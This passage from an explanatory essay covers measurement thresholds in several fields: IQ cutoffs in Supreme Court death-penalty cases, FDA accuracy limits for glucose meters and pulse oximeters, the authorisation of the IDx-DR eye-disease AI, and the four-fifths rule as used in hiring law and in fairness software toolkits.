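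Whether evidence other than IQ counts depends on what the 70 represents. If an IQ of 70 defines the first criterion, then Smith's lack of a bank account cannot show that he meets it. If the criterion is "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning" and IQ is only a proxy, other evidence may count. Jackson took the second view at the hearing. Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined most of Alito's dissent, but not the part on the errors in Smith's case.

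Thomas joined all of it and wrote separately that the court should overrule *Atkins*. He argued that the framers meant to forbid cruel methods of punishment, and that the common law had exempted only people who could not tell good from evil, whose IQs were generally around 25. He added that Smith could read at an eleventh-grade level. On this view, neither the score of 70 nor its margin of error matters under the Constitution.

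### Whether IQ is the right thing to measure

Better statistics can show how uncertain an IQ score is, but not whether a court should decide the case on IQ. The psychiatrists' diagnostic manual that Kennedy quoted in *Hall* says that someone with a score above 70 may have such severe problems in daily life that he functions like people with lower scores. Even if a perfect test showed that Smith's true IQ was 74, a court that follows the manual would still have to find out how well he functioned in daily life.

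Alabama considers evidence about everyday skills much worse than an IQ score. In Smith's case, witnesses testified about whether he had bought groceries, cooked or taken a bus, and some were relatives remembering events from decades earlier. Difficulties with such tasks are only moderately correlated with intelligence, and depression, anxiety or autism can also cause them. Justice Alito added that whether a man cooked his own food has little to do with how much he deserves punishment.

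That is a fair criticism, but IQ has a similar weakness. The justices in *Atkins* were concerned with blame and deterrence, and an IQ test doesn't directly measure whether someone can control an impulse. Alabama itself described any further rule as "a proxy on top of a proxy for the ultimate issue of moral desert". In difficult cases, it prefers to let the sentencing jury weigh a defendant's intelligence along with his background and his crime. American courts did this before *Atkins*, and Hall received his death sentence under that system despite the finding of lifelong disability.

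### Consistency and manipulation

The states' best argument for a numeric cutoff is that it treats similar prisoners alike. In Smith's case, the trial judge admitted that the outcome "largely" came down to which expert she believed. Another judge could have believed the other expert, and an appeals court would probably have had to accept that finding too. A fixed method would reduce this variation only if the state chose it in advance, along with the confidence level and any correction for old test norms, which Alabama had not done.

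The states also worry that prisoners will deliberately do badly to avoid execution. A prisoner can choose to score below his ability but not above it. In *Hall*, Alito cited a textbook that says a sharp, unexplained drop in scores after imprisonment can be strong evidence of faking. Smith's scores show no such drop. He scored 75 and 74 at school, long before the murder, and his own expert recorded the highest score of all. School tests are especially useful because the child had no death sentence to avoid.

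If a single test can decide the case, either side could also exploit the rule by asking for more tests. Suppose the standard error is 2.5 points and the errors are independent. If one 95% range that reaches 70 is enough to protect the prisoner, someone with a true IQ of 76 has a 33% chance of protection with one test and an 86% chance with five. If one range entirely above 70 is enough for the state, someone with a true IQ of 70 has a 2.5% chance of losing protection with one test and a 12% chance with five. With a median or mean, an extra test is much less likely to change the result in favour of the side that asked for it.

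## Accuracy limits for blood glucose meters and a diagnostic AI

Courts use an IQ test's margin of error to judge how far to trust a score, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide how much error to permit in a medical device before a company may sell it. The law gives the FDA only general standards for this decision. A new kind of device needs a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". A device much like one already on the market needs "substantial equivalence" to it, which roughly means that it has the same use and is at least as safe and effective.

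Makers of home blood glucose meters rely on substantial equivalence. A person with diabetes pricks a finger, puts a drop of blood on a test strip and gets a reading in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Many people use that reading to decide how much insulin to inject. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours, and too little over several years damages the eyes and kidneys. If regulators only compared each new meter with an older one, they could accept an inaccurate meter because it matched another inaccurate meter, so they also need a numeric limit for accuracy.

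The usual accuracy limit combines two of the tolerances defined earlier. When a regulator asks for 95% of readings to be within 15% of a laboratory result, the 15% is a measurement tolerance and the 95% is a performance tolerance.

### Who chose 15%

In 1987, the American Diabetes Association proposed that every meter reading between 30 and 400 mg/dL be within 10% of the true value, counting the user's errors as well as the meter's. In the mid-1990s, after a large trial had shown how much patients benefit from close glucose control, it lowered the limit to 5% but counted only the meter's error.

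The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body made up of national standards institutes, was much more lenient. Regulators, health professionals and manufacturers worked together on its 2003 standard for home meters, ISO 15197, which allowed errors of up to 20% and let one reading in twenty exceed that. The 2013 edition lowered the limit to 15%. *More accurate self-testing results for diabetes patients with new ISO standard* (Lazarte, 2013) quotes the project leader, Alan Cariski, who expected better readings to help patients make better decisions about food and insulin. The announcement mentions no study supporting the 15% limit.

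Karon, Boyd and Klee simulated hospital insulin dosing with meters of different accuracy. Many intensive-care units were then using insulin to hold patients' glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, which left little room for a meter that read too high. Westgard's *Getting a better grip on Glucose Meter Quality* reports how often the simulated dose was wrong by two steps or more on the hospital's scale.

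| Error allowed | Doses two steps off | Larger dosing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.2% | none |

Karon and his colleagues settled on a limit of 15%. Their results would also have supported a stricter limit, since 10% would have prevented most of the remaining errors. Other experts wanted 5% or 10%, according to the Academy of Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine. The choice probably also depended on what manufacturers could achieve. The FDA says in its current guidance that it expects meters to be able to meet its goals with available technology.

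The FDA held a public meeting on meter accuracy in March 2010. In January 2014 it published two drafts, one for home meters and one for hospital meters, and the two documents developed differently after that.

| Document | Main limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2003 | 95% within 20% (15 mg/dL below 75) | none |
| ISO, 2013 | 95% within 15% (15 mg/dL below 100) | 99% in the two safest zones of an "error grid" |
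| FDA home meters, 2014 draft and 2016 | 95% within 15% | 99% within 20% |
| FDA hospital meters, 2014 draft | 99% within 10% (7 mg/dL below 70) | 100% within 20% |
| FDA hospital meters, 2016 | 95% within 12% (12 mg/dL below 75) | 98% within 15% (15 mg/dL below 75) |

Leslie Landree of the FDA said in a webinar, *Final Guidance Documents* (2016), that the agency had loosened the hospital goals because of comments on the draft, which numbered in the hundreds (FDA, 2018). By then the reason for very tight limits had also weakened, because a large trial had found more deaths among intensive-care patients whose glucose doctors kept very low. Many hospitals now aim for about 150 or 180 mg/dL.

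According to Mezher's *FDA finalizes blood glucose monitor guidances* (2020), industry also objected to the 2016 documents, and the FDA revised both. The version still in force for home meters, FDA's *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use* (2020), keeps the accuracy goals of the 2014 draft. ISO confirmed its 2013 edition in 2018 and is now revising it. Comments on a committee draft closed on 12 March 2026, according to *In vitro diagnostic test systems*, a listing by Albania's standards office (DPS).

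The FDA does not recognise the 2013 ISO standard, partly because it wanted better accuracy at low glucose levels. At a true level of 60 mg/dL, ISO's tolerance of 15 mg/dL allows a reading as high as 75, while the FDA's 15% allows at most 69. Doctors usually treat anything under 70 as low blood sugar, so a meter can meet the ISO limit and still miss a low that it would have to show under the FDA's. A manufacturer whose meter is unreliable at very low levels can have it display "LOW" below 50 mg/dL instead of a number.

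The FDA's figures are goals set out in nonbinding guidance. FDA reviewers may find a meter substantially equivalent even if it misses the goals, for example because other features make up for the lower accuracy. A meter that meets the goals can still fail on other grounds, such as being impossible to disinfect.

### What a wrong reading does to a dose

In an example with invented but ordinary figures, a woman wants to lower her glucose to 100 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50. If her true level is 200, she needs two units. A meter that reads 15% high shows 230, so she injects 2.6 units and ends at 70. A meter that reads 20% high shows 240, so she injects 2.8 units and ends at 60.

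| True glucose | Correct dose | Meter 15% high: dose and result | Meter 20% high: dose and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 unit | 1.45 units, 78 mg/dL | 1.6 units, 70 mg/dL |
| 200 | 2 units | 2.6 units, 70 mg/dL | 2.8 units, 60 mg/dL |
| 300 | 4 units | 4.9 units, 55 mg/dL | 5.2 units, 40 mg/dL |

She always ends up as many mg/dL below her target as the meter read too high, so no single percentage limit matches the danger at every glucose level. To stay at 70 mg/dL or above, she needs a meter that reads no more than 15% high when her glucose is 200, 10% high at 300, and 7.5% high at 400.

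The tolerance treats high and low errors alike, though their effects differ. If the meter reads 15% low at 200, she takes 1.4 units and ends at 130, which does little harm in one afternoon. Her insulin pen can also cancel the benefit of a better meter. If it delivers only whole units, she would round both 2.6 and 2.8 up to three and end at 50 with either meter.

Real patients eat, exercise and test again, so researchers use more elaborate simulations. Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton (2017), in *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy*, modelled 43 commercial meters in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps for 30 days. (Fortwaengler worked for Roche, which makes meters.) A meter's bias, its average tendency to read high or low, affected both long-term glucose control and the number of severe lows. A 15% limit does not test for bias separately, so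 a meter that always reads 10% high would have every reading within the limit.

There is less evidence from patients. *The Financial Impact of Inaccurate Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* acknowledges that no human trial had yet demonstrated the clinical effect of inaccurate meters. The link between a 15% error and harm is therefore based mostly on models of how people would respond to a wrong reading.

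Bias becomes visible when someone changes meters. A caller to the FDA's webinar described a patient whose old meter showed 100 when the new one showed 130 or 140. He said the manufacturer's helpline had told them that the FDA allows a 30% difference between brands. Landree replied that the FDA has no such criterion and does not compare meters with each other. But the helpline's figure is close to what the limits permit. If the true value is 100, one meter may show 85 and another 115. Both are within the 15% limit, although the second reading is 35% higher than the first. Under the older limit of 20%, they could show 80 and 120.

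### Error grids

An error grid plots a meter's glucose readings against the true levels and is divided into zones of increasing danger, based on the treatment each reading would lead to. Clarke and colleagues introduced the best-known one in 1987, and *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* explains its five zones. Readings in zone A are within 20% of the true value. Readings in zone B are further off but would not lead to wrong treatment. Readings in zone C would lead the patient to treat a problem that isn't there. In zone D, the reading looks normal although the patient's glucose is dangerously high or low. In zone E, the reading is high when glucose is low, or the reverse.

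A reading of 360 for a true 300 and a reading of 84 for a true 70 are both 20% too high. The first patient needs insulin either way, though less than the reading would call for, while the second may not notice that her glucose is almost too low. An error grid can distinguish these two errors because it rates them by clinical risk rather than by percentage.

The zones come from opinion, however. For the "consensus" grid that ISO adopted in 2013, Parkes and colleagues surveyed 100 specialists in 1994. *Experimental and probabilistic model validation of ultrasonic MEMS transceiver* notes that intensive insulin treatment was not yet widely accepted then and today's fast-acting insulins were not available. A later "surveillance" grid drew on ratings from 206 clinicians and 28 other people, and replaced the zones with a risk score from 0 to 4. *The Diabetes Technology Society error grid and trend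 accuracy matrix* describes a newer grid by 89 experts, which uses the same five zones for finger-prick meters and for sensors that people wear continuously.

Grids also depend on who the patient is. According to *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia*, nobody has developed one for newborns, whose treatment differs from that of adults. An adult grid may therefore set the wrong accuracy requirement for meters used on newborns.

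### Seventy-three readings a year

Someone who tests four times a day takes 1,460 readings a year. If at least 95% are within 15% of the true value, up to 73 are not, or about six a month. The 95% rule does not limit the size of those errors, so a meter could show 250 once a week when the true value is 50 and still comply.

The second limits in the table partly address this. Under the FDA's home goals, no more than about 15 readings a year should be off by over 20%. If a meter's errors follow a bell curve and it just meets the first goal, 99.1% of its readings fall within 20%, so it also meets the second. The second goal therefore matters for meters that are usually accurate but occasionally make large errors. It still sets no maximum error for the remaining 1% of readings.

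The FDA's draft for hospital meters set an absolute maximum error, requiring every reading to be within 20%. Whether a meter passes such a test depends heavily on luck. If one reading in a thousand is off by more than 20%, the meter has a 30% chance of failing a study with 350 readings, the number the FDA recommends. A smaller study would be easier to pass, which gives the manufacturer a reason to test less. Some intensive-care specialists nevertheless proposed a maximum. *Continuous glucose control in the ICU* repeats their suggestion that 98% of readings be within 12.5% and the remaining 2% within 20%.

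For home meters, the FDA instead requires the manufacturer to explain every reading more than 20% off and why the error would not endanger users "when billions of tests are performed". A large error therefore leads to an inquiry instead of an automatic failure. This seems sensible, because a reviewer can learn more from an error's cause than from its size. A one-off mistake with a test strip may never recur, but some older meters registered maltose, a sugar in certain hospital treatments, as glucose, and would have given the same patient misleading readings at every test.

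### Testing meters already on sale

Manufacturers, not the FDA, test the meters and submit the data. The agency acknowledges that most of these studies take place in idealised conditions and may overstate a meter's accuracy. When the non-profit Diabetes Technology Society began its testing programme in 2014, nobody in the United States was systematically checking meters after the FDA had cleared them.

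*Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors* (Klonoff, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of 18 FDA-cleared meters bought from ordinary suppliers. The meters covered about 90% of the systems Americans used from 2013 to 2015. Trained staff at three clinics tested them on 1,035 people and compared the readings with laboratory measurements. Each meter went through three separate studies, and nobody involved could identify the brands until the results were final. To pass a study, a meter needed about 91 of every 100 readings to be within 15% of the laboratory value, or within 15 mg/dL at levels below 100 mg/dL. Six meters passed all three studies, five passed two, three passed one, and four passed none.

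The 12 meters were on the market before the FDA's 2016 guidance, and many manufacturers had presumably aimed at the older limit of 20%, so the failures don't show that the meters had become worse since the FDA cleared them. As a rough check, in the detailed figures from Klonoff and colleagues, 13 of the 18 meters had at least 95% of their readings within 20%, or within 20 mg/dL at levels below 100. That test is slightly more generous than the 2003 ISO standard, so at least five meters missed even the old standard. Most of the others that failed had met a limit that was no longer strict enough.

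The current FDA goals would be harder to meet. Only the six meters that passed every study had 95% of all their readings within the 15% limit. One of them, Abbott's FreeStyle Lite, had 1.9% of its readings more than 20% off, so it would miss the second goal. Abbott provided the programme's initial funding, but the blinding makes it unlikely that this influenced the results, and another Abbott meter failed one of its studies.

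Passing a single study is weak evidence that a meter is accurate. A meter with 90% of its readings within the limit has about a 45% chance of getting at least 91 out of 100 within it in one study, but only a 9% chance of doing so in all three of three studies. Some meters' scores varied between studies much more than chance would explain. Abbott's other meter, sold by Walmart as the ReliOn Ultima, scored 96%, 97% and then 75%. Differences between batches of test strips are a plausible cause, since the chemical reaction happens on the strip. The FDA now asks manufacturers how they decide whether a batch is good enough to sell.

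LifeScan's OneTouch Verio passed two of the three studies. In a reply published in diaTribe's *Are Blood Glucose Meters Accurate?*, LifeScan cited seven years of data with more than 70,000 readings. That is far more than the 319 readings Klonoff and colleagues had for the same meter, but LifeScan collected the data itself.

The results look less alarming on the surveillance grid. Of the 5,584 readings from all 18 meters, 598 were outside the 15% limit. On the grid, 286 readings carried some risk, but only seven carried moderate risk and none severe. At that rate, a person testing four times a day would get about two moderately risky readings a year. Four of the seven came from one meter, the Gmate Smart, whose users could expect about 18 a year. These figures probably understate the risk in home use, where no trained person does the testing.

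European results were similar. *System accuracy evaluation of 18 CE-marked current-generation blood glucose monitoring systems* (Pleus, Baumstark and colleagues, 2020) tested meters bought from pharmacies in eight countries. All had the CE mark, which meters need for sale in the European Union and which manufacturers often obtain by following ISO 15197. Fourteen of the 18 met the ISO limit of 95% of readings within 15%. The best meter had 95% of its readings within 7.7% and the worst within 19.7%, a difference buyers would not see from a pass mark alone. Two meters passed with 190 of 200 readings within the limit, and another failed with 189.

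FDA clearance is still some evidence that a meter is accurate. *A Review of Blood Glucose Monitor Accuracy* (2018) covers 58 publications on 143 meters and finds that the odds of meeting the 2013 ISO standard were 2.2 times as high for FDA-cleared meters as for others. The FDA also wants companies to print accuracy results on the box so that people can compare meters before buying.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

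An overall accuracy figure can also hide a group of patients for whom a device works badly. For example, glucose meters tend to read too high for people with anaemia, who have a low share of red cells in their blood, and this could lead them to take too much insulin. The FDA therefore requires manufacturers to test blood samples with different shares of red cells and report the average error at each level.

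For a long time the FDA required much less of pulse oximeters, which shine light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Guidance from 2013 allowed a typical fingertip device a root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives large errors more weight) of up to 3 percentage points. A study needed as few as ten healthy volunteers, including at least two with dark skin.

Suppose a device has an error of 2 points for eight volunteers with light skin. It can then have an error of almost 5.4 points for the two with dark skin and still pass, because √((8 × 2² + 2 × 5.4²) ÷ 10) is about 3. The guidance ensured that companies tested the device on people with dark skin but did not require it to work equally well for them.

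In 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests from the same patients. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96%, the true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A hospital that gives oxygen or a bed only below a certain reading would turn away more Black patients who need it, even with the same threshold for everyone.

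In January 2025, the FDA proposed new guidance that called for at least 150 volunteers with a range of skin tones, whom researchers would classify with a standard colour scale and an optical measurement of the skin. Companies would have to compare the device's accuracy between groups as well as meet an overall limit. The comparison directly addresses the fault in the old average. The guidance does less for patients in the short term, because hospitals and families already own many oximeters tested under the old guidance.

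### An AI that diagnoses eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a medical diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both of the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

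No similar device was on the market, so the FDA could not ask for substantial equivalence and had to decide whether there was a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Before the trial, the company, IDx, set goals of sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and compared the software's answers with those of an expert centre that used more detailed images.

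| | Software referred them | Software cleared them |
|---|---|---|
| 198 people with more than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| 621 people without it | 65 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%, both above their goals. But only 198 people in the study had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, and the true figure could be a little under the 85% goal. The interval for specificity, about 87% to 92%, is entirely above its goal. The FDA is stricter when deciding whether untrained staff may run a simple laboratory test. It generally recommends that the lower end of the interval be above 92%, which FDA staff equate with 95% acceptable results in a sample of 360.

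The table also leaves out about 4% of patients, whose photographs the software could not grade. A clinic has to send them to a specialist or photograph them again, which adds to the system's cost but does not affect its sensitivity or specificity.

Fixing the goals in advance prevented IDx from choosing a favourable threshold after seeing the data, as Alabama could have done with its methods for combining IQ scores, but it did not make the goals right. A missed patient may wait a year for the next test, while a false alarm sends someone to a specialist unnecessarily. Of the people the software referred, 27% did not have the disease. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has it, that share would be about 52% at the same accuracy.

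The FDA's regulation for this type of software requires companies to measure sensitivity and specificity and to test the product under realistic conditions, but it doesn't adopt 85% and 82.5%, or any other figures, as general minimums. Later companies can claim substantial equivalence to IDx-DR, which probably makes its results the practical benchmark. The FDA can accept different figures for a disease in which a missed case is more dangerous, but a company starting work on a new product has less guidance on how accurate it must be than a maker of glucose meters does.

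AI software also changes more easily than a meter. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, a company can submit a plan describing future changes to its software, along with the tests and pass marks for each new version. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release those versions without a new application. In January 2025 the agency proposed that makers of AI devices report accuracy separately for relevant groups of patients. The company still runs the tests. Klonoff and colleagues could check glucose meters by buying them from ordinary suppliers, but checking a new version of retinal software would require a clinic, a camera and several hundred people with diabetes.

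## The four-fifths rule in hiring and in fairness software

The four-fifths rule is similar to the FDA's accuracy goals for glucose meters, which are not binding but which manufacturers have good reason to design for. Since 1978, U.S. federal agencies have treated a hiring process as suspect under this rule if it selects one group at less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate of the most successful group. The agencies meant the rule as a way to decide which employers to investigate, but software developers later built it into their products as a definition of fairness.

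### Disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers at a higher rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

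A disparate impact case has up to three steps. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact, though very few cases succeed this way.

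Title VII does not specify how large a difference between groups must be to count as disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, and three other federal agencies gave a figure in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact, and generally do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence. However, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting has changed who applies.

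An employer whose process has an adverse impact must validate it by showing, through detailed professional methods, that it selects people who can do the job. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that validation is complex and costly, so employers had a strong incentive to keep the ratio above four-fifths.

### A compromise between 70% and 90%

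Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation of the 80% figure. The best account they could find is an anecdote in a later handbook on employment testing, in which some drafters wanted 70%, others wanted 90%, and they compromised on 80%. The drafters also wanted a statistical test, but the commission's consultants could not realistically carry one out. The drafters settled on a ratio that anyone could calculate, and saw no need for significance tests if an employer met it.

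The figure entered federal practice in a 1974 memo and appeared in the guidelines four years later. By then the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and had to choose among them. In March 1979 questions and answers clarifying the guidelines, the agencies wrote that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition" but as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies.

### Three employers

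In these invented examples, equal numbers of men and women apply to each employer.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Women expected if sex made no difference | Shortfall in standard deviations | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 44.5 | 1.6 | about 16% |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.9 | 65% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | 4,550 | 12.8 | almost zero |

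The first employer's ratio is below 0.80. If it selected one more woman, the ratio would be exactly 0.80 and the agencies would generally take no action, although its methods would be the same.

The second employer fails because of chance. If an employer this size hired eight people by lottery from ten men and ten women, only a draw of four men and four women would give a ratio of at least 0.80. The lottery would produce some other split, and so fail the test for one sex or the other, 65% of the time.

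The third employer passes, although it selected 900 fewer women than men and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The rule's designers assumed that nobody would need to test such an employer for statistical significance.

The last three columns show how a significance test works. The third employer selected 9,100 of 20,000 people. If sex made no difference, about 4,550 of them would be women, with a standard deviation of about 35. The actual number is 450 lower, or 12.8 standard deviations. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the selection of grand juries, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance an unlikely explanation. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least two standard deviations about 5% of the time, which is a common cutoff.

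Courts use several such tests. Fisher's exact test counts all possible outcomes, as in the example of the hat, while the chi-squared test uses an approximation. For the first employer, Fisher's test gives about 16% and the usual chi-squared test about 12%, so the choice doesn't matter there, but it can when the result is near the cutoff. In *Stevenson v. City & County of San Francisco* (2016), which Watkins and Chen cite, two experts disagreed about whether a disparity was significant mainly because one used Fisher's test and the other chi-squared.

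Significance also has a weakness, because it depends on how many people apply. An employer that selects six of ten men and two of ten women selects men at three times the rate of women, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 17% of the time, so the result is not significant. A company that selects 50% of a million men and 49.8% of a million women has a significant gap of 2.8 standard deviations, although the difference hardly matters. Courts therefore usually consider both the size of the gap and how likely chance alone would be to produce it, without a fixed formula for combining them.

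### How courts treat the ratio

The Supreme Court wrote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that the four-fifths rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Raghavan and Kim collect appeals court decisions that agree. A ratio below 0.80 was enough to start a case in some of these decisions but not in others, particularly those with few applicants. Employers with higher ratios have also had to defend their practices.

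A high selection ratio may not rule out a disparate impact, as *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) shows. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years about 1.3% of Black officers and 0.3% of white officers tested positive for cocaine. If passing the test counts as selection, the selection rates are 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99. But Black officers failed more than four times as often, and the difference was statistically significant. The appeals court refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive and held that the officers had shown a disparate impact.

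The ratio can therefore vary widely depending on whether one counts the people who pass or the people who fail. It also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, while the second passes with 0.81. Hiring Black applicants at the white rate would mean 5 more hires per 1,000 Black applicants at the first employer and 170 more at the second.

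### From a signal to a definition

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), the computer scientist Michael Feldman and four colleagues turned the rule into a formula. A data set "has disparate impact" if the minority's rate of good outcomes, divided by the majority's, is 0.80 or less. They wrote that they used this value only for notational convenience. Watkins and Chen compare the formula with the 1978 guidelines and find that it changed the rule in several ways.

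The most important change was that the formula defines a low ratio as disparate impact, regardless of business necessity or alternatives. Under the guidelines, a low ratio is evidence that leads federal agencies to look more closely at an employer. The formula also applies to any decision, including loans and bail, although the agencies wrote the guidelines for employment.

The formula's arithmetic differs from the guidelines' in two other ways. First, the formula allows only two groups. Suppose an employer selects 50% of 600 white applicants, 52% of 300 Asian applicants and 30% of 100 Black applicants. Under the guidelines, an investigator compares Black applicants with the most successful group and gets a ratio of 0.58. A programmer using the formula might combine all the non-white applicants, whose joint rate is 46.5%, and get 0.93. Second, the formula divides by the majority's rate even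 if the majority did worse. If an employer selects 30% of a white majority and 50% of everyone else, the formula gives 1.67, which indicates no disparate impact, while the guidelines give 0.60.

The formula spread through fairness toolkits, software packages that developers use to check their models for bias. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven of them in February 2022.

| Toolkit | Downloads | Suggests an 80% threshold |
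|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 391,898 | No |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 178,736 | Yes |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | Yes |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,159 | Yes |
| Salesforce Einstein, FairPlay and H2O.ai | not public | Yes |

Audit-AI's documentation incorrectly described the ratio as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as how often a model wrongly flags members of each group. FairPlay used the ratio to rate mortgage lending, although the federal fair lending rules don't mention it as a test of disparate impact.

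Microsoft deliberately left the threshold out of Fairlearn, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for one there, found none, and borrowed the 80% threshold from IBM's toolkit. People who have to decide whether a model passes want a number, and they will probably use a familiar one if nobody gives them a better one.

Downloads are a rough measure of influence, since one person can download a package many times and never use this function. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they cannot show the 2015 formula caused the toolkits to adopt the threshold, and that nobody yet has data on how the toolkits have affected the people discrimination law protects.

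### From auditing to optimising

A court looks at the ratio after an employer has made its decisions, but a developer can use it while building the model that will make them. Raghavan and Kim describe this as changing the computer's instruction from finding the model that makes the most accurate predictions to finding the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.80.

Hiring software companies often build a model, compare how often it selects people from different groups, remove the data that contribute most to any significant gap, and rebuild the model until it passes the four-fifths rule. This can be what the law is meant to encourage, if the removed data were irrelevant to the job. But a developer who aims only for a selection-rate ratio of 0.80 has no reason to look for other barriers irrelevant to the job once the model reaches it.

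Industrial psychologists also checked ratios before employers used their tests, but they weighed the result against other evidence and could choose a different test. In an automated search, the computer makes this trade-off, and the developer may never learn which other models were possible. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model works. A program that selects people at random can't predict who will do well, but with enough applicants its ratio will be close to 1.

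### Reaching 0.80 without removing the barrier

Suppose a warehouse company's software rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history, even though such gaps do not predict job performance. It passes 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.70. The company could raise this ratio in several ways, and Raghavan and Kim warn about the first three.

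| What the company does | Men passed | Women passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Discourages people with gaps from applying | 500 of 950 | 350 of 800 | 0.83 |
| Adds 100 well-qualified women to its test data | 500 of 1,000 | 440 of 1,100 | 0.80 |
| Measures only a more lenient first stage | 900 of 1,000 | 750 of 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Rejects 63 more men for another irrelevant reason | 437 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
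| Drops the rule about gaps | 520 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.92 |

The first method changes who counts as an applicant:

1. The company puts a question about continuous employment at the start of its online form.
2. Anyone who reports a gap sees a message that the job is unlikely to suit them.
3. Fifty men and 200 women close the page before they submit anything, so the company does not count them as applicants.
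4. The software then passes the same 500 men and 350 women as before, but the women's selection rate rises from 35% to almost 44%, and the ratio from 0.70 to 0.83.

The women who left are no better off than if the software had rejected them, and they no longer appear in the data.

The second method works when a company tests its software before using it, because the company then has to guess who will apply. If 90 of the 100 women added to the test data pass, the ratio reaches 0.80, even though the software will treat real applicants exactly as before.

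In the third method, the company lets almost everybody through the first stage but ranks them by the old score. Recruiters then call the same 500 men and 350 women from the top of the list. An investigator who compared the original applicants with the people called would find a ratio of 0.70, but a software vendor may test only its own stage.

With the fourth method, the ratio improves because men do worse, and no woman benefits. Only the last row removes the unjustified barrier.

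The ratio can also fall when an employer makes an extra effort to recruit women. If the company recruits 200 more women and 40 of them pass, it now selects 390 of 1,200 women, and the ratio drops from 0.70 to 0.65. The agencies foresaw this in 1978, so they made an exception for special recruiting. A toolkit cannot apply that exception if it receives only the selection rates.

Some hiring software selects from people who haven't applied. Raghavan and Kim give the example of software that searches a website's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter. The company could compare those ten with everyone on the site, with people in the same industry, or only with people who have the right qualifications, and choose whichever comparison gives the best ratio.

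This form of Goodhart's law is hard to detect because every figure the company reports can be accurate. Neither Raghavan and Kim nor Watkins and Chen document a company using these methods to deceive anyone, though, so it is unclear how common the methods are. A company could also use most of them by accident. For example, a vendor whose test data contain too many well-qualified women may sincerely believe its product passes.

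### The case for a crude screen

The rule's defenders can reply that the realistic alternative for most employers is no check at all. Four numbers are enough to calculate the ratio. An investigator doesn't need a statistician, access to the software or any knowledge of how rejected applicants would have performed. An agency with 80,000 investigations a year needs a test about this simple, and an employer that knows the threshold can check itself before anyone complains.

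The four-fifths ratio's crudeness can be an advantage. More sophisticated tests compare a model's predictions with data on who did well, but that data usually comes from the employer's own records. If managers rated women's performance unfairly low, a model that predicts low ratings for women will look accurate. The ratio does not depend on those ratings, so it would still reveal the gap in selection rates.

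Raghavan and Kim also cite research showing that developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but produce very different gaps between groups. Without a screen, a developer may use the first accurate model and never find out that a fairer one was available.

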